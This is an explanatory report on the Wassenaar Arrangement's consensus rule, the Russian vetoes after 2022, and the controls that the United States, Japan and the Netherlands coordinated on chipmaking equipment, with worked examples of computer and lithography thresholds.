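# The Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule, the shift to controls agreed among allies, and decision rules for international AI definitions

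## What is the Wassenaar Arrangement, and how does it change its lists?

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that keeps two common lists, one of weapons and one of civilian technologies with military uses. Members agree to control exports of everything on both lists. The group is named after the suburb of The Hague where governments agreed to found it in 1995, and a small secretariat runs it from Vienna. Its members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Ukraine, Russia and 26 of the 27 EU states, but not China. All 42 members must agree to any change to the lists. Since 2022 Russia has reportedly blocked several major additions, and the United States and some of its allies have instead put controls on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and quantum technology into their own laws. Any international body that maintained shared definitions of AI systems would also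 have to decide what to do when one member objects.

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission, called a license, before sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The reason for controlling tanks and missiles is obvious, but it is harder to decide when to control dual-use items, which are civilian goods, software or technologies that also have military uses, such as lasers, precise machine tools and fast computers. Requiring a license for every laser would disrupt ordinary trade, so governments publish control lists that describe by technical parameters the items that need one. For example, one entry in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) covers optical fiber more than 500 meters long that the manufacturer rates to withstand a tensile stress of two billion newtons per square meter.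 Weaker or shorter fiber falls outside that entry, and an exporter can use a data sheet to check whether the entry applies.

The dual-use list has nine categories of this kind, running from special materials to aerospace and propulsion. The Munitions List has 22 main entries.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Western governments had coordinated their export controls since 1949 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. CoCom had no treaty behind it and worked by unanimous consent. Its members could veto one another's exports to the Soviet bloc, so a company could lose a sale that its own government was willing to allow.

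CoCom lost its target when the Cold War ended. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Transparency & Responsibility since 1996*, CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to dissolve it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. They kept applying its lists at home while they negotiated a successor. Russia joined the talks in September 1995, together with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, and so became one of the 33 founding members. The first plenary meeting, in April 1996, broke off because the members could not reach consensus on every issue, but they reached agreement in July.

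The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, which the West had built to keep technology from Moscow. The new regime included Russia, so its founders gave it a different purpose. Its founding text, the Initial Elements, commits members to preventing "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods and promises that the Arrangement will "not be directed against any state or group of states" (*Basic Documents*, 2015). Brockmann describes this as a move away from CoCom's practice of aiming controls at a set of adversaries (*The multilateral export control regimes*, in the 2023 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute).

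### What one member can stop, and what it cannot

Descriptions of Wassenaar as a body without a veto are right about exports and wrong about the lists.

Under the Initial Elements, each state alone decides whether to allow or refuse an export. Suppose Germany refuses a license for an item on the Sensitive List, a subset of the dual-use list with stricter reporting duties. France can still approve the same sale, and nobody can overrule it. If France does so within three years of the refusal, it must notify the other members, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60.

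A single member can block any change to the lists, because the Initial Elements require consensus for all decisions. A decision passes only if no participating state objects, and members can consent by staying silent. In 2004, for example, they amended an appendix on reporting by a "silence procedure", under which a text passes unless a member objects before a deadline.

With a Wassenaar veto, one state can therefore block a change to the common lists, but nothing else. Russia cannot use it to stop a Dutch company's shipment, to force the Dutch government to license one, or to stop the Netherlands from controlling an item that is not on the lists. Members undertake to control everything on the lists, and the founding text does not ban them from controlling more. However, it does promise that the Arrangement will not impede "bona fide civil transactions", which critics of extra national controls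 could cite.

Any member can veto the deletion of an old entry as well as the addition of a new one. One entry, which covered technical data on certain manufacturing processes, stood unaltered from 1996 until the members dropped it in December 2021. By then, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), makers of golf clubs and cars were using such processes routinely. The bureau is the office in the US Commerce Department that writes the rules for dual-use exports. The public doesn't know whether a member had resisted an earlier deletion or nobody had proposed one, because the members keep their deliberations confidential. Outsiders learn of an objection only when an official talks or a document leaks.

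The lists bind members politically but not legally. Brockmann notes that this is true of all four main export control regimes (the other three deal with nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology). An entry acquires legal force only when a state writes it into national law. A footnote to the Initial Elements shows that some members took the political commitment loosely, since Russia and Ukraine regarded the dual-use list as "a reference list" to help them select goods for control. The same footnote named France until 2009, when France asked the other members to remove its name.

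The Arrangement also admits new members by consensus, so every existing member must accept an applicant. The applicant must produce or export arms or industrial equipment, run effective export controls and follow the main non-proliferation agreements. India was the most recent country to join, in 2017.

The Arrangement has no procedure for removing a member, since the Initial Elements have a section on admission but none on suspension or expulsion. Inside U.S. Trade's *BIS considering ‘what comes next’ for multilateral export control regimes* reports that a US Commerce Department official acknowledged this. The other 41 members could propose adding a procedure, but that would itself require consensus. WorldECR (2024), a trade publication, quotes the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, as saying that Russia would not vote for its own removal, and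 that it has no wish to leave because membership lets it veto proposals that could harm it.

### The yearly cycle

A proposal to change the lists starts with a national government. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security drafts it and consults technical advisory committees, which bring in specialists from outside the government. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Planning New Emerging Tech Controls, Preparing for Virtual Wassenaar Meetings* (2021) describes one such consultation in March 2021, ahead of that spring's talks.

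The proposal then goes to the Experts Group, the Wassenaar body that deals with the lists. The group meets each spring and autumn to negotiate parameters, exemptions and wording. Because of the confidentiality rule, the best source on these meetings is leaked American diplomatic cables. The U.S. State Department's *Cable 09UNVIEVIENNA214* (2009) covers a round from 30 March to 9 April 2009. The group reviewed 53 national proposals and agreed on 15, a record for a spring meeting, with partial agreement on three more. Ten of the 15 were American. Only Russia reserved its position on a revised control on satellite navigation systems, meaning that it withheld agreement for the time being.

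Smaller technical meetings take place over the summer. In June 2009, thirteen states sent people to at least part of a ten-day session on thirteen topics, including infrared sensors and information security. The U.S. State Department's *Cable 09UNVIEVIENNA337* (2009) describes delegates refining drafts there for the autumn round. Many proposals that fail in April are ready by October. For the 2008 cycle, the U.S. State Department's *Cable 08UNVIEVIENNA559* (2008) counts 15 of 17 American proposals as agreed by the end of the autumn meeting. American diplomats were reporting on their own work in these cables, and one country's success rate is not the group's. Still, the figures show that the group agreed on a lot under a rule that required every member, including Russia, to consent.

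Once the experts agree on a change, it goes to the plenary, where all the members are represented, for a formal decision. The plenary normally meets once a year, in December. A proposal that meets no resistance can go from the spring meeting to adoption in about nine months, but one that misses December waits a year. In 2020 the pandemic kept delegates from meeting, the Arrangement made no progress on its lists, and the American proposals rolled over to 2021. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* puts the time for adding a new technology at up to three years.

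Even then no exporter has a new duty until governments act. Members have agreed to put changes into effect as soon as possible, which has meant very different things:

- The fast case in the United States is the set of changes from December 2010, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2010 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2011) put into force on 20 May 2011, a little over five months later.
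- Changes from December 2018 were still arriving in US law on 11 September 2020, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020). That is 21 months.
- The European Union updates its list once a year for all the regimes together. As the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2024* sets out, the European Commission adopted the changes of 2023 on 5 September 2024, the Parliament and the member governments then had two months to object, and publication followed on 7 November.
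- The next EU update, with the changes of 2024, took effect on 15 November 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*.

Including the nine months of negotiation, an uncontested change takes between fourteen months and two and a half years to get from the spring meeting into US law. Governments can move faster when they choose to. After the December 2021 plenary, the bureau brought four controls on emerging technologies into force the following August and left the remaining changes until 2023. While changes are being adopted, companies in different member states work under different versions of what is nominally one list.

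### One entry in numbers

The entry for computers is an example of what the members negotiate over. It covers digital computers whose "adjusted peak performance" (APP) exceeds 70 weighted teraflops. A weighted teraflop is a trillion adjusted calculations per second, and the technical note in the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2022 list defines the adjustment.

For each processor in the machine, count the additions and multiplications it can perform in one clock cycle on numbers at least 64 bits long. Multiply by the number of cycles per second. The result is the processor's rate, R. Then multiply R by a weight, W, which is 0.9 for a vector processor (a design with built-in instructions for working on long arrays of numbers at once) and 0.3 for any other. The sum over all n processors is the computer's score:

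APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

An imaginary server has 32 ordinary processors that share memory, each performing 1,000 such operations per cycle at 2.5 billion cycles per second. Each processor therefore performs 2.5 trillion operations per second, which the weight of 0.3 reduces to 0.75 trillion, so the server scores 24 weighted teraflops. If next year's processors perform 1,600 operations per cycle at the same speed, the same server fitted with them will score 38.4.

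Until December 2021 the limit was 29, and the second server would have needed a license while the first would not. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that manufacturers' servers with 32 processor sockets had come close to 29 weighted teraflops and would probably exceed it with the processors of 2022. Banks, hospitals and genetics researchers, among others, were buying more database servers. The plenary therefore raised the limit to 70, which the members expected to last a few years.

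Governments had been revising the computer entry for a long time. A statement attached to the December 1998 list committed them to review it six months after the latest amendments took effect. A US law of the same period, which still refers to an older measure called composite theoretical performance, requires a report to Congress 60 days before the computer limit changes. That requirement is one reason the new figure of 70 became US law only on 14 March 2023, fifteen months after the plenary.

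The bureau expected the increase to leave the number of license applications unchanged, since it only kept pace with the hardware. Because Wassenaar's members decide by consensus, a threshold like this one stays in place if they fail to agree on a new one. As computers improve, the old threshold covers more and more ordinary machines, so the control becomes stricter without any decision to tighten it.

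What the limit covers depends as much on how performance is measured as on the number. A processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers scores zero, however fast it is. Machines linked only by a local network are counted separately. The same list sets a lower limit, 24 weighted teraflops, for the software and know-how used to develop or produce computers. These rules were not designed for AI chips, and the United States uses a different measure for those chips that also counts operations on shorter numbers.

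### Entries that expire

When the members cannot agree, the existing text of nearly every entry stays in force by default. A few entries, however, have carried a validity note, which gives a date when the control lapses unless all the members agree to renew it.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statements of Understanding and Validity Notes*, which accompanied the December 1998 list, contain four validity notes. These set dates for controls to expire or be renewed. The control on machine tools would expire on 5 December 2000. The control on technology for diamond-like carbon would expire on 1 November 1999, though the members could extend it by one year. A software entry in the computer category came up for renewal every two years, and one paragraph of the encryption rules had an end date for its application to software. By December 2022 only one note remained, on an item of gas turbine engine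 technology, valid until 31 December 2024.

A validity note presumably helps to win over a hesitant government, because the control will end unless that government agrees to renew it. But the note also shifts the veto from states that want to keep the control to states that want to end it. One state can keep an ordinary entry on the list even if the other 41 want it removed, whereas an entry with a validity note expires on a set date if any one state refuses to renew it.

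## What did Russia block after 2022, and was the consensus rule to blame?

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia reportedly vetoed American proposals to add quantum technology to the Wassenaar lists. Major proposals on semiconductors and industrial 3D printing seem to have failed as well, probably for the same reason. But the chairs of the four plenaries from 2022 to 2025 named about 30 other decisions about the lists that Russia could have blocked but didn't.

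The consensus rule let Russia block proposals, but it is less clear whether the rule was to blame. The rule had been in force since 1996, with Russia as a member throughout, and members adopted new controls on chip technology under it as late as December 2021.

### The plenaries since the invasion

The members could still agree on new controls in December 2021, two months before the war. *Export Regulations Updated to Reflect Multilateral Regime Changes*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists among them controls on two materials for a new class of semiconductors (gallium oxide and diamond), software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, and a combustion technology for gas turbines. Chipmakers use gate-all-around transistors in their most advanced chips, so Russia agreed to controls on technology near the industry's leading edge.

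The next plenary took place in Vienna on 30 November and 1 December 2022, the first regular one since 2019 because of the pandemic. Brockmann reports that governments had submitted 105 proposals for that year's review of the lists. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), the Irish chair, Eoin O'Leary, gave two examples of new controls, one on supersonic flight technology and one on rim-driven motors for submarines, in which the motor forms a ring around the propeller. The members also updated entries on computers, lasers, submunitions and grenades, aircraft ground equipment, satellite-navigation jammers and motion sensors. The number of proposals that passed is not public.

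One decision from that meeting suggests that Russia was not refusing everything. The entries on sub-orbital craft, technology for the lawful interception of communications, and digital investigation tools still carried validity notes, so Russia could have ended all three controls by refusing to renew them. Instead, the members removed the notes and made the controls permanent.

Other subjects remained under discussion, including quantum technologies, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), communications interception and drone jamming. Brockmann expected these to need more time whatever happened in Ukraine.

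The 2023 plenary lasted one day, 30 November. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023), the Indian chair, Jaideep Mazumdar, reported new controls on equipment for producing "certain electronic components", an update on high-performance electronics, and clarifications on subjects from sonar to encryption. He did not identify the components. The University of Liège lists some details: new parameters for signal analyzers and converters, and a change to the entry on noise-reduction equipment for ships. When the UK government wrote the 2023 munitions changes into British law, it called them "routine technical updates" in a notice to exporters, *NTE 2024/04* (2024).

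The members did not agree that year on the key emerging technologies, which they had been discussing for several years. Brockmann and his co-author Lauriane Héau attribute this partly to the speed of technical change and partly to geopolitics. They report that Russia blocked American proposals on certain quantum technologies.

In December 2024 the Italian chair, Debora Lepre, announced two new controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). One put sub-orbital spacecraft and their components on the Munitions List, and the other covered technology for producing the metal alloy powders used in high-performance 3D printers. The members also clarified an entry on coated wafers for making semiconductors. The control on powder technology is surprising because additive manufacturing was one of the contested subjects. Three months earlier the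 United States had put additive manufacturing items, along with semiconductor and quantum items, under its own national controls through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). The members could evidently agree on one part of additive manufacturing while other parts moved into national law.

The 2025 plenary, on 3 and 4 December, produced the fewest new controls. The Japanese chair, Kaifu Atsushi, named none in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The members updated or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites. They removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and lighting systems, which they judged no longer militarily significant. Russia may not be the only reason for so few new controls,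 since the United States had cut back its participation that year.

South Korea took over the chair for 2026, with a plenary due in December to mark the Arrangement's 30th anniversary. In late November, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page still showed the December 2025 lists as current.

Counting only the subjects that the chairs named gives the following:

| Plenary | New controls | Entries updated or clarified | Validity notes removed | Entries removed |
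|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

These are minimum figures, because the chairs were giving examples and one subject can cover several entries. The differences between the years are too small to mean much. More importantly, none of the four chairs mentioned a proposal that had failed, so a reader with only their statements would not know that the members had disagreed about anything.

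### How good is the evidence against Russia?

Because the members' deliberations are confidential, the case against Russia rests on what officials have said, and on researchers who talk to officials.

The most direct testimony of a Russian veto concerns quantum technology. Brockmann and Héau base their report of it on a public talk by Alan Estevez, who then ran the Bureau of Industry and Security and so was in a position to know what had happened to its proposals. But he was also defending a policy of acting outside Wassenaar, and a Russian veto was a good argument for that policy.

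The usual source for the broader claim that Russia had blocked important controls on emerging technologies is testimony that Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, gave to the Senate Banking Committee on 28 February 2023. When he spoke, only one plenary had taken place since the invasion. Brockmann and Héau also count his testimony among the proposals and discussions of a new regime, so he too had a reason to make the claim, which may still be true.

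The Dutch trade minister's remarks from March 2023 are weaker evidence. When announcing national controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, the minister said that the Netherlands would also propose them in Wassenaar, but that consensus was unlikely and Russia might block the proposal. The remarks show what one allied government expected to happen to a proposal it had not yet made. Such expectations can lead governments to go elsewhere without any veto.

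The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) says Russia has reportedly blocked important controls on emerging technologies in Wassenaar, but it isn't independent confirmation, because it cites only page 13 of Wolf's testimony for this claim. The Commission has no seat in Wassenaar, although 26 EU governments do. Elsewhere in the paper, the Commission blames "certain members", in the plural, for hampering decisions in the regimes.

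By 2025 the Commission no longer hedged. Explaining that year's update of the EU list, it wrote that the regimes had made only a limited number of changes in 2024 because they had struggled to agree, and it attributed the difficulty to Russia's behavior since the invasion. It did not describe particular vetoes, but EU governments that sit in Wassenaar could have contradicted it if it had been wrong.

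Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), where Brockmann works, also became more definite. They wrote "reportedly" about the events of 2023, but *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the summary of 2025 in SIPRI's latest yearbook, states that several additions failed "due to a Russian veto". In June 2026 Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI described Russia's vetoes of new list items as arguably the most significant challenge facing the regimes. SIPRI's researchers have spoken at meetings of the chemical and missile regimes, so they have better access to delegates than most outsiders.

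The war also gave Russia a new reason to object. In 2022 the United States, the EU and other supporters of Ukraine relied partly on the regimes' control lists to decide which dual-use goods to deny Russia. Any new item Russia allowed onto the lists could therefore be added to the embargo against it. It is unclear why Russia nevertheless consented to the submarine motors.

This is good evidence that Russia vetoed additions to the lists, and fairly good evidence that quantum technology was among them. It is much weaker evidence of which other proposals Russia stopped, and it cannot show that Russia was the only objector. A government that dislikes a proposal has no reason to speak up if it knows that Russia will object anyway. Brockmann and Héau write that "one or a small number" of states blocked consensus in the disputes over who should chair the regimes. The later national controls reduce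 this doubt but don't remove it. A growing number of states, and the EU, have adopted controls on items that the members had discussed in Wassenaar. Those governments are unlikely to have secretly objected to the items, but other members might have.

### Chairs and public statements

Russia's use of consensus is easier to see in the other regimes, where it affected appointments and public statements as well as lists.

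Russia held the rotating chair of the 35-member Missile Technology Control Regime when it invaded Ukraine. Most other members stopped working with the Russian chair, who carried on alone with visits to countries outside the regime, beginning with Belarus a week after the invasion. Switzerland took over at the October 2022 plenary, where members failed to agree on a public statement, as they did again in 2023. The 48-member Nuclear Suppliers Group also went two years without an agreed statement.

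Choosing a chair had once been difficult because few governments wanted the work. After the invasion several governments volunteered, but Russia would accept very few of them. Brazil ended up chairing the missile and nuclear regimes at overlapping times, and after the 2023 missile plenary members appeared not to have agreed on who would succeed Brazil there.

Wassenaar was less affected, partly because its plenary ends with a statement by the chair, while the other two regimes try to agree on a text in the name of all members. Russia could block their statements by refusing to approve a text, but the Wassenaar chair could still report through the usual channel.

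That detail does not explain the appointments. The Wassenaar chair passed from Ireland to India, then to Italy, Japan and South Korea, and the last three have all joined sanctions against Russia. In 2022 the members also agreed on a new head of the secretariat, the Hungarian diplomat György Molnár. So Russia was selective about what it blocked, both between regimes and within them.

### The Australia Group, which has no Russian member

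The Australia Group coordinates controls on goods that could help a country make chemical or biological weapons. It has 43 participants, counting the EU, and like the other regimes it decides by consensus. Russia is not a member. If the consensus rule alone were enough to cause a blockage, the Australia Group should have had one too.

| Regime | Russia a member? | List changes in 2022 | List changes in 2023 |
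|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | No | Added four marine toxins; removed cholera toxin; revised pathogen entries | Added dipropylamine, a chemical weapons precursor; set a detection limit for toxic gas monitors |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Yes | A few editorial changes and clarifications | Revised descriptions of vibration test and telemetry equipment |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Yes | Two small technical changes | Added controls related to heavy-water production; narrowed or clarified others |
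| Wassenaar Arrangement | Yes | Added submarine motors and supersonic flight technology; updated others | Added equipment for making certain electronic components; updated others |

The Australia Group kept working after that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) brought several of its recent decisions into US law, including controls on neosaxitoxin and on automated peptide synthesizers, laboratory machines that build short chains of amino acids. The synthesizers matter more for the comparison than the toxin does, because they are modern equipment with many civilian users, and such items are the hardest to handle on control lists. The Australia Group's participants also agreed in 2022 on language strongly condemning Russia's actions, when the missile and nuclear regimes could not agree on any statement.

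This suggests, but doesn't prove, that consensus among 40-odd governments is workable when none of them is in open conflict with the rest. The contrast in the table is not very sharp. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added controls in 2023 even though Russia was a member, and all three regimes with Russian members were still changing their lists in 2024. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists new versions from March for missiles, July for nuclear dual-use goods and December for Wassenaar.

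The subject matter also differs. Experts can define a toxin or a chemical by name, and the definition will still be correct in ten years. Two treaties already ban chemical and biological weapons, and dipropylamine is not the subject of a trade war. Governments that agree easily about toxins could still disagree about a lithography machine that earns a Dutch company billions of euros.

Comparing Wassenaar's record before 2022 with its record since then avoids some of these problems. The members have been the same 42 states since India joined in 2017, and the consensus rule has not changed. In December 2021 they agreed on controls for new semiconductor materials and advanced chip-design software, but from 2022 on they could not agree on quantum technology. Something other than the rule or the membership must have made the difference, and the war is the obvious candidate.

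But American aims also changed in 2022. The items members adopted in 2021 were narrow: two materials, one kind of design software and one combustion technology. On 7 October 2022 the United States put its own controls on advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them, which affected a much larger trade. Some governments that had accepted the narrow controls might have balked at the broad ones, even in peacetime.

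### Wassenaar was slow before the war

Changes to the Arrangement's lists had been shrinking for years, judging by the tables of amendments it publishes after plenaries. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2012) and *Summary of Changes* (2017) each fill six pages. The *Summary of Changes* (2018) fills four, and the *Summary of Changes* (2021) fills three, although it covers everything since the 2019 list. Page counts are a crude measure, since a row can record anything from a new control to the removal of a stray full stop, as one does in the 2018 table. Still, the decline began while relations with Russia were good enough for the members to agree on chip-design software.

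The best-known failure of the earlier period had little to do with Russia. In December 2013 the members added controls on "intrusion software", meaning software that gets past a computer's defenses to extract data or take control. They wanted to restrict the sale of surveillance tools to repressive governments. The new entries covered the systems that generate, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not cover the software itself. Controlling it would have made anyone whose infected laptop crossed a border a criminal exporter.

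That last part caused trouble because security researchers share this kind of knowledge whenever they report a flaw to a software maker in another country, and under the new wording they might have needed a license to do so. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a US version in 2015, companies and researchers objected so strongly that the bureau never put it into force, and American negotiators asked Wassenaar members for different wording. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The United States published its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision.

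No member's delegation saw the problem in time, so the consensus rule did not prevent the mistake, and removing Russia from Wassenaar would not have improved the first draft. The rule did make the mistake harder to fix, because once the entry was on the list, every member had to agree to any correction. Governments that had already adopted the 2013 text had to work with it in the meantime.

Brockmann points out that controls on emerging technologies are hard to write as lists because the entries go out of date so quickly. A threshold based on this year's quantum computers may cover far too many machines by the time countries write it into national law. The members were already arguing about such questions before the invasion.

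The difficulty of finding parameters is a good explanation for the lack of agreement in 2022. By 2024, however, the United States and several partners had adopted national controls on the same technologies. If those governments could settle on parameters, that difficulty was no longer what kept the items off the Wassenaar list.

American chip controls also fitted badly with Wassenaar's promise not to target any state, since they were aimed at China. The United States had been tightening restrictions on semiconductor exports to China since 2018, four years before the invasion. It announced the October 2022 controls almost eight weeks before Wassenaar's first plenary after the invasion, so they were not a response to a veto at that meeting, although American officials may well have expected one.

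The members could have got around that promise by wording an entry on chipmaking equipment neutrally, as they do for lasers. But the entry would not have given the United States what it wanted, because each government decides alone which licenses to refuse. Even if Russia had left in 2022 and the other 41 members had put every tool on the American list into the common lists, the Netherlands and Japan could have approved every sale to China. The United States would still have had to persuade each government separately to refuse licenses.

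Russia's veto therefore explains why certain entries are missing from the Wassenaar lists, but much less about why the United States began to coordinate its chip policy with a few chosen allies.

### Is Wassenaar paralyzed?

Critics, most of them American, say the regimes are outdated and too slow for emerging technologies. Some want to replace or supplement them with a new regime that excludes Russia. The European Commission wrote of a "blockage" in its white paper and questioned whether such regimes can deliver results at times of serious geopolitical tension.

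SIPRI's researchers have maintained every year since the invasion that the regimes can still function. Brockmann wrote of 2022 that the conflict had made the regimes' work harder but had "clearly not" made it impossible. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, SIPRI's yearbook summary for 2024, again describes regimes under strain but still making incremental updates. Brockmann also objects that critics often judge the regimes by how well they serve one side in a geopolitical contest, when the members set them up to prevent proliferation and dangerous arms build-ups.

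The Arrangement's own officials go further. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026) told the members of the Arms Trade Treaty in August that the lists were a global standard and a public good. He said that they were updated annually and that the Arrangement held regular discussions with 45 partner countries outside it, but he did not mention vetoes.

The critics' claim that Wassenaar was paralyzed can explain why quantum controls failed, why the chairs had so few new controls to announce, and why governments began to write items from the Wassenaar talks into their own laws. But a paralyzed body would not have reached decisions on sub-orbital spacecraft and metal powders, or made three expiring entries permanent with Russia's help. It also would not have removed obsolete entries in 2025, since a deletion needs the same unanimity as an addition.

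SIPRI's account covers these cases and also explains why the proposals for a replacement regime have gained so little traction and why countries outside Wassenaar still copy its lists. Its weakness is that a count of updates treats them all alike, even though a clearer entry on paragliders does not make up for a missing one on quantum computers. The UK government, in *NTE 2025/13* (2025), described a later batch of munitions-list changes as replaced or deleted definitions and editorial amendments. Such changes keep a list usable for exporters and customs officers, but they do little about a technology that the list has never covered.

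"Paralyzed" is thus wrong for the Arrangement as a whole but close to right for the additions that its Western members wanted most. Still, Bromley and Maletta note that Wassenaar gave governments a place to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing before they adopted them at home. When Russia vetoes a proposal, experts from 40 other delegations have already had the chance to debate its parameters, and the rules do not prevent their governments from using the text.

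## How did the United States, Japan and the Netherlands coordinate controls on chipmaking equipment?

Companies from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sell roughly 90 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment. Their governments could therefore keep the best machines from China without asking the other 39 members of Wassenaar, including Russia. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023, and all had controls in force by that September. But they never agreed on how strict to be, and by December 2026 the US Congress was close to extending American rules to Dutch and Japanese machines.

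Chip factories build circuits up in layers. Deposition tools lay down thin films of material, lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the silicon wafer, etching tools cut away what the pattern leaves exposed, and inspection tools look for defects. A few companies dominate each step:

| Machine | Main makers | Approximate position |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon, Canon (Japan) | ASML has about 90 percent of sales |
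| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Together about 90 percent |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan); ASM International (Netherlands) | The leader differs by technique |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials (US); Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec (Japan) | KLA alone has more than half |

If the United States alone refused to sell etching tools, a Chinese factory could buy them from Tokyo Electron in Japan. No American company makes advanced lithography machines, the most important tool, so the United States depended on the Dutch government to restrict their sale.

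### The machine that was already on the list

ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. The Wassenaar list covers lithography machines whose light source has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometers, and the EU's list copies that entry. The Dutch government therefore did not need a new law to refuse licenses for EUV exports. It had licensed a sale to a Chinese chipmaker, but after American lobbying it did not renew the license when it expired in mid-2019. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

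Russia's veto didn't affect this because the entry was already on the list. But the entry didn't cover the generation of machines before EUV, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometers. The best DUV machines, called immersion scanners, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A factory can use them to make far more advanced chips than a single exposure would allow by exposing the same layer several times. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, made 7-nanometer-class chips this way.

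### From one country's rule to three

On 7 October 2022 the United States, acting alone, issued a rule that added certain deposition tools to its control list. The rule also required a license for any item under US jurisdiction, listed or not, if the item was for a Chinese factory making advanced chips. Advanced chips meant logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometers or below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. Officials would normally refuse licenses for Chinese-owned factories, a policy known as a presumption of denial. Americans also needed a license to help advanced-chip factories in China, even with foreign equipment. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

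The rule stopped Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA from selling to these factories, while Tokyo Electron and ASML still could. So American officials wanted Japan and the Netherlands to adopt matching controls quickly. Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, said that November that her country would not copy the American measures one for one. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, complained that his company had already given up EUV sales to China while American toolmakers kept selling there.

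Officials from the three governments agreed on the outline of a deal in Washington in late January 2023. They published no text, so outsiders have had to infer the terms from what each government did next.

In December 2020, nearly two years before the American rule, the Dutch cabinet adopted a confidential framework for semiconductor export licenses. It made the framework public in a December 2022 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Officials were to weigh three aims: keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted military uses, avoiding strategic dependence on others, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. The third aim is economic and can count for or against a broad control.

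Schreinemacher announced the new controls on 8 March 2023, in a letter published as the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). She proposed a national list alongside the Wassenaar proposal, which she doubted would pass. The letter mentions talks with "international partners" but names no foreign country except Russia, leaving out both the United States and China.

Japan's trade ministry acted next, issuing an ordinance on 23 May 2023 that added 23 kinds of equipment to the Japanese control list, effective 23 July. Eleven were for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The list covers far more chipmaking steps than the Dutch one, as one would expect given that Japanese industry makes machines for nearly every step. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the measure was not aimed at any particular country.

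The Netherlands published its order, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, on 30 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. It covered immersion scanners, three kinds of deposition equipment, the protective membranes for EUV masks, and the machines that make those membranes. Related software and technical knowledge needed a license too.

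### One machine on three lists

The immersion scanner shows how much a control can depend on a technical note. The Wassenaar entry and the Dutch one both cover machines that can print features of 45 nanometers or less. They calculate the smallest feature with the same formula:

smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and K is a constant that reflects how much the factory's process can improve the resolution. The best immersion scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. With Wassenaar's K of 0.35, the result is 50 nanometers, so the machine is not controlled. The Dutch order sets K at 0.25, which gives 36 nanometers, so the same machine is controlled. A scanner without the water film has an aperture of about 0.93, which gives 52 nanometers even with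 the lower K, so it remains uncontrolled.

The Dutch order added a condition on overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed. Only scanners with an overlay error of 1.50 nanometers or less needed a license. ASML said in a statement reproduced by the technology site TechPowerUp that this covered the NXT:2000i and its successors. Older immersion scanners could still go to China without a license.

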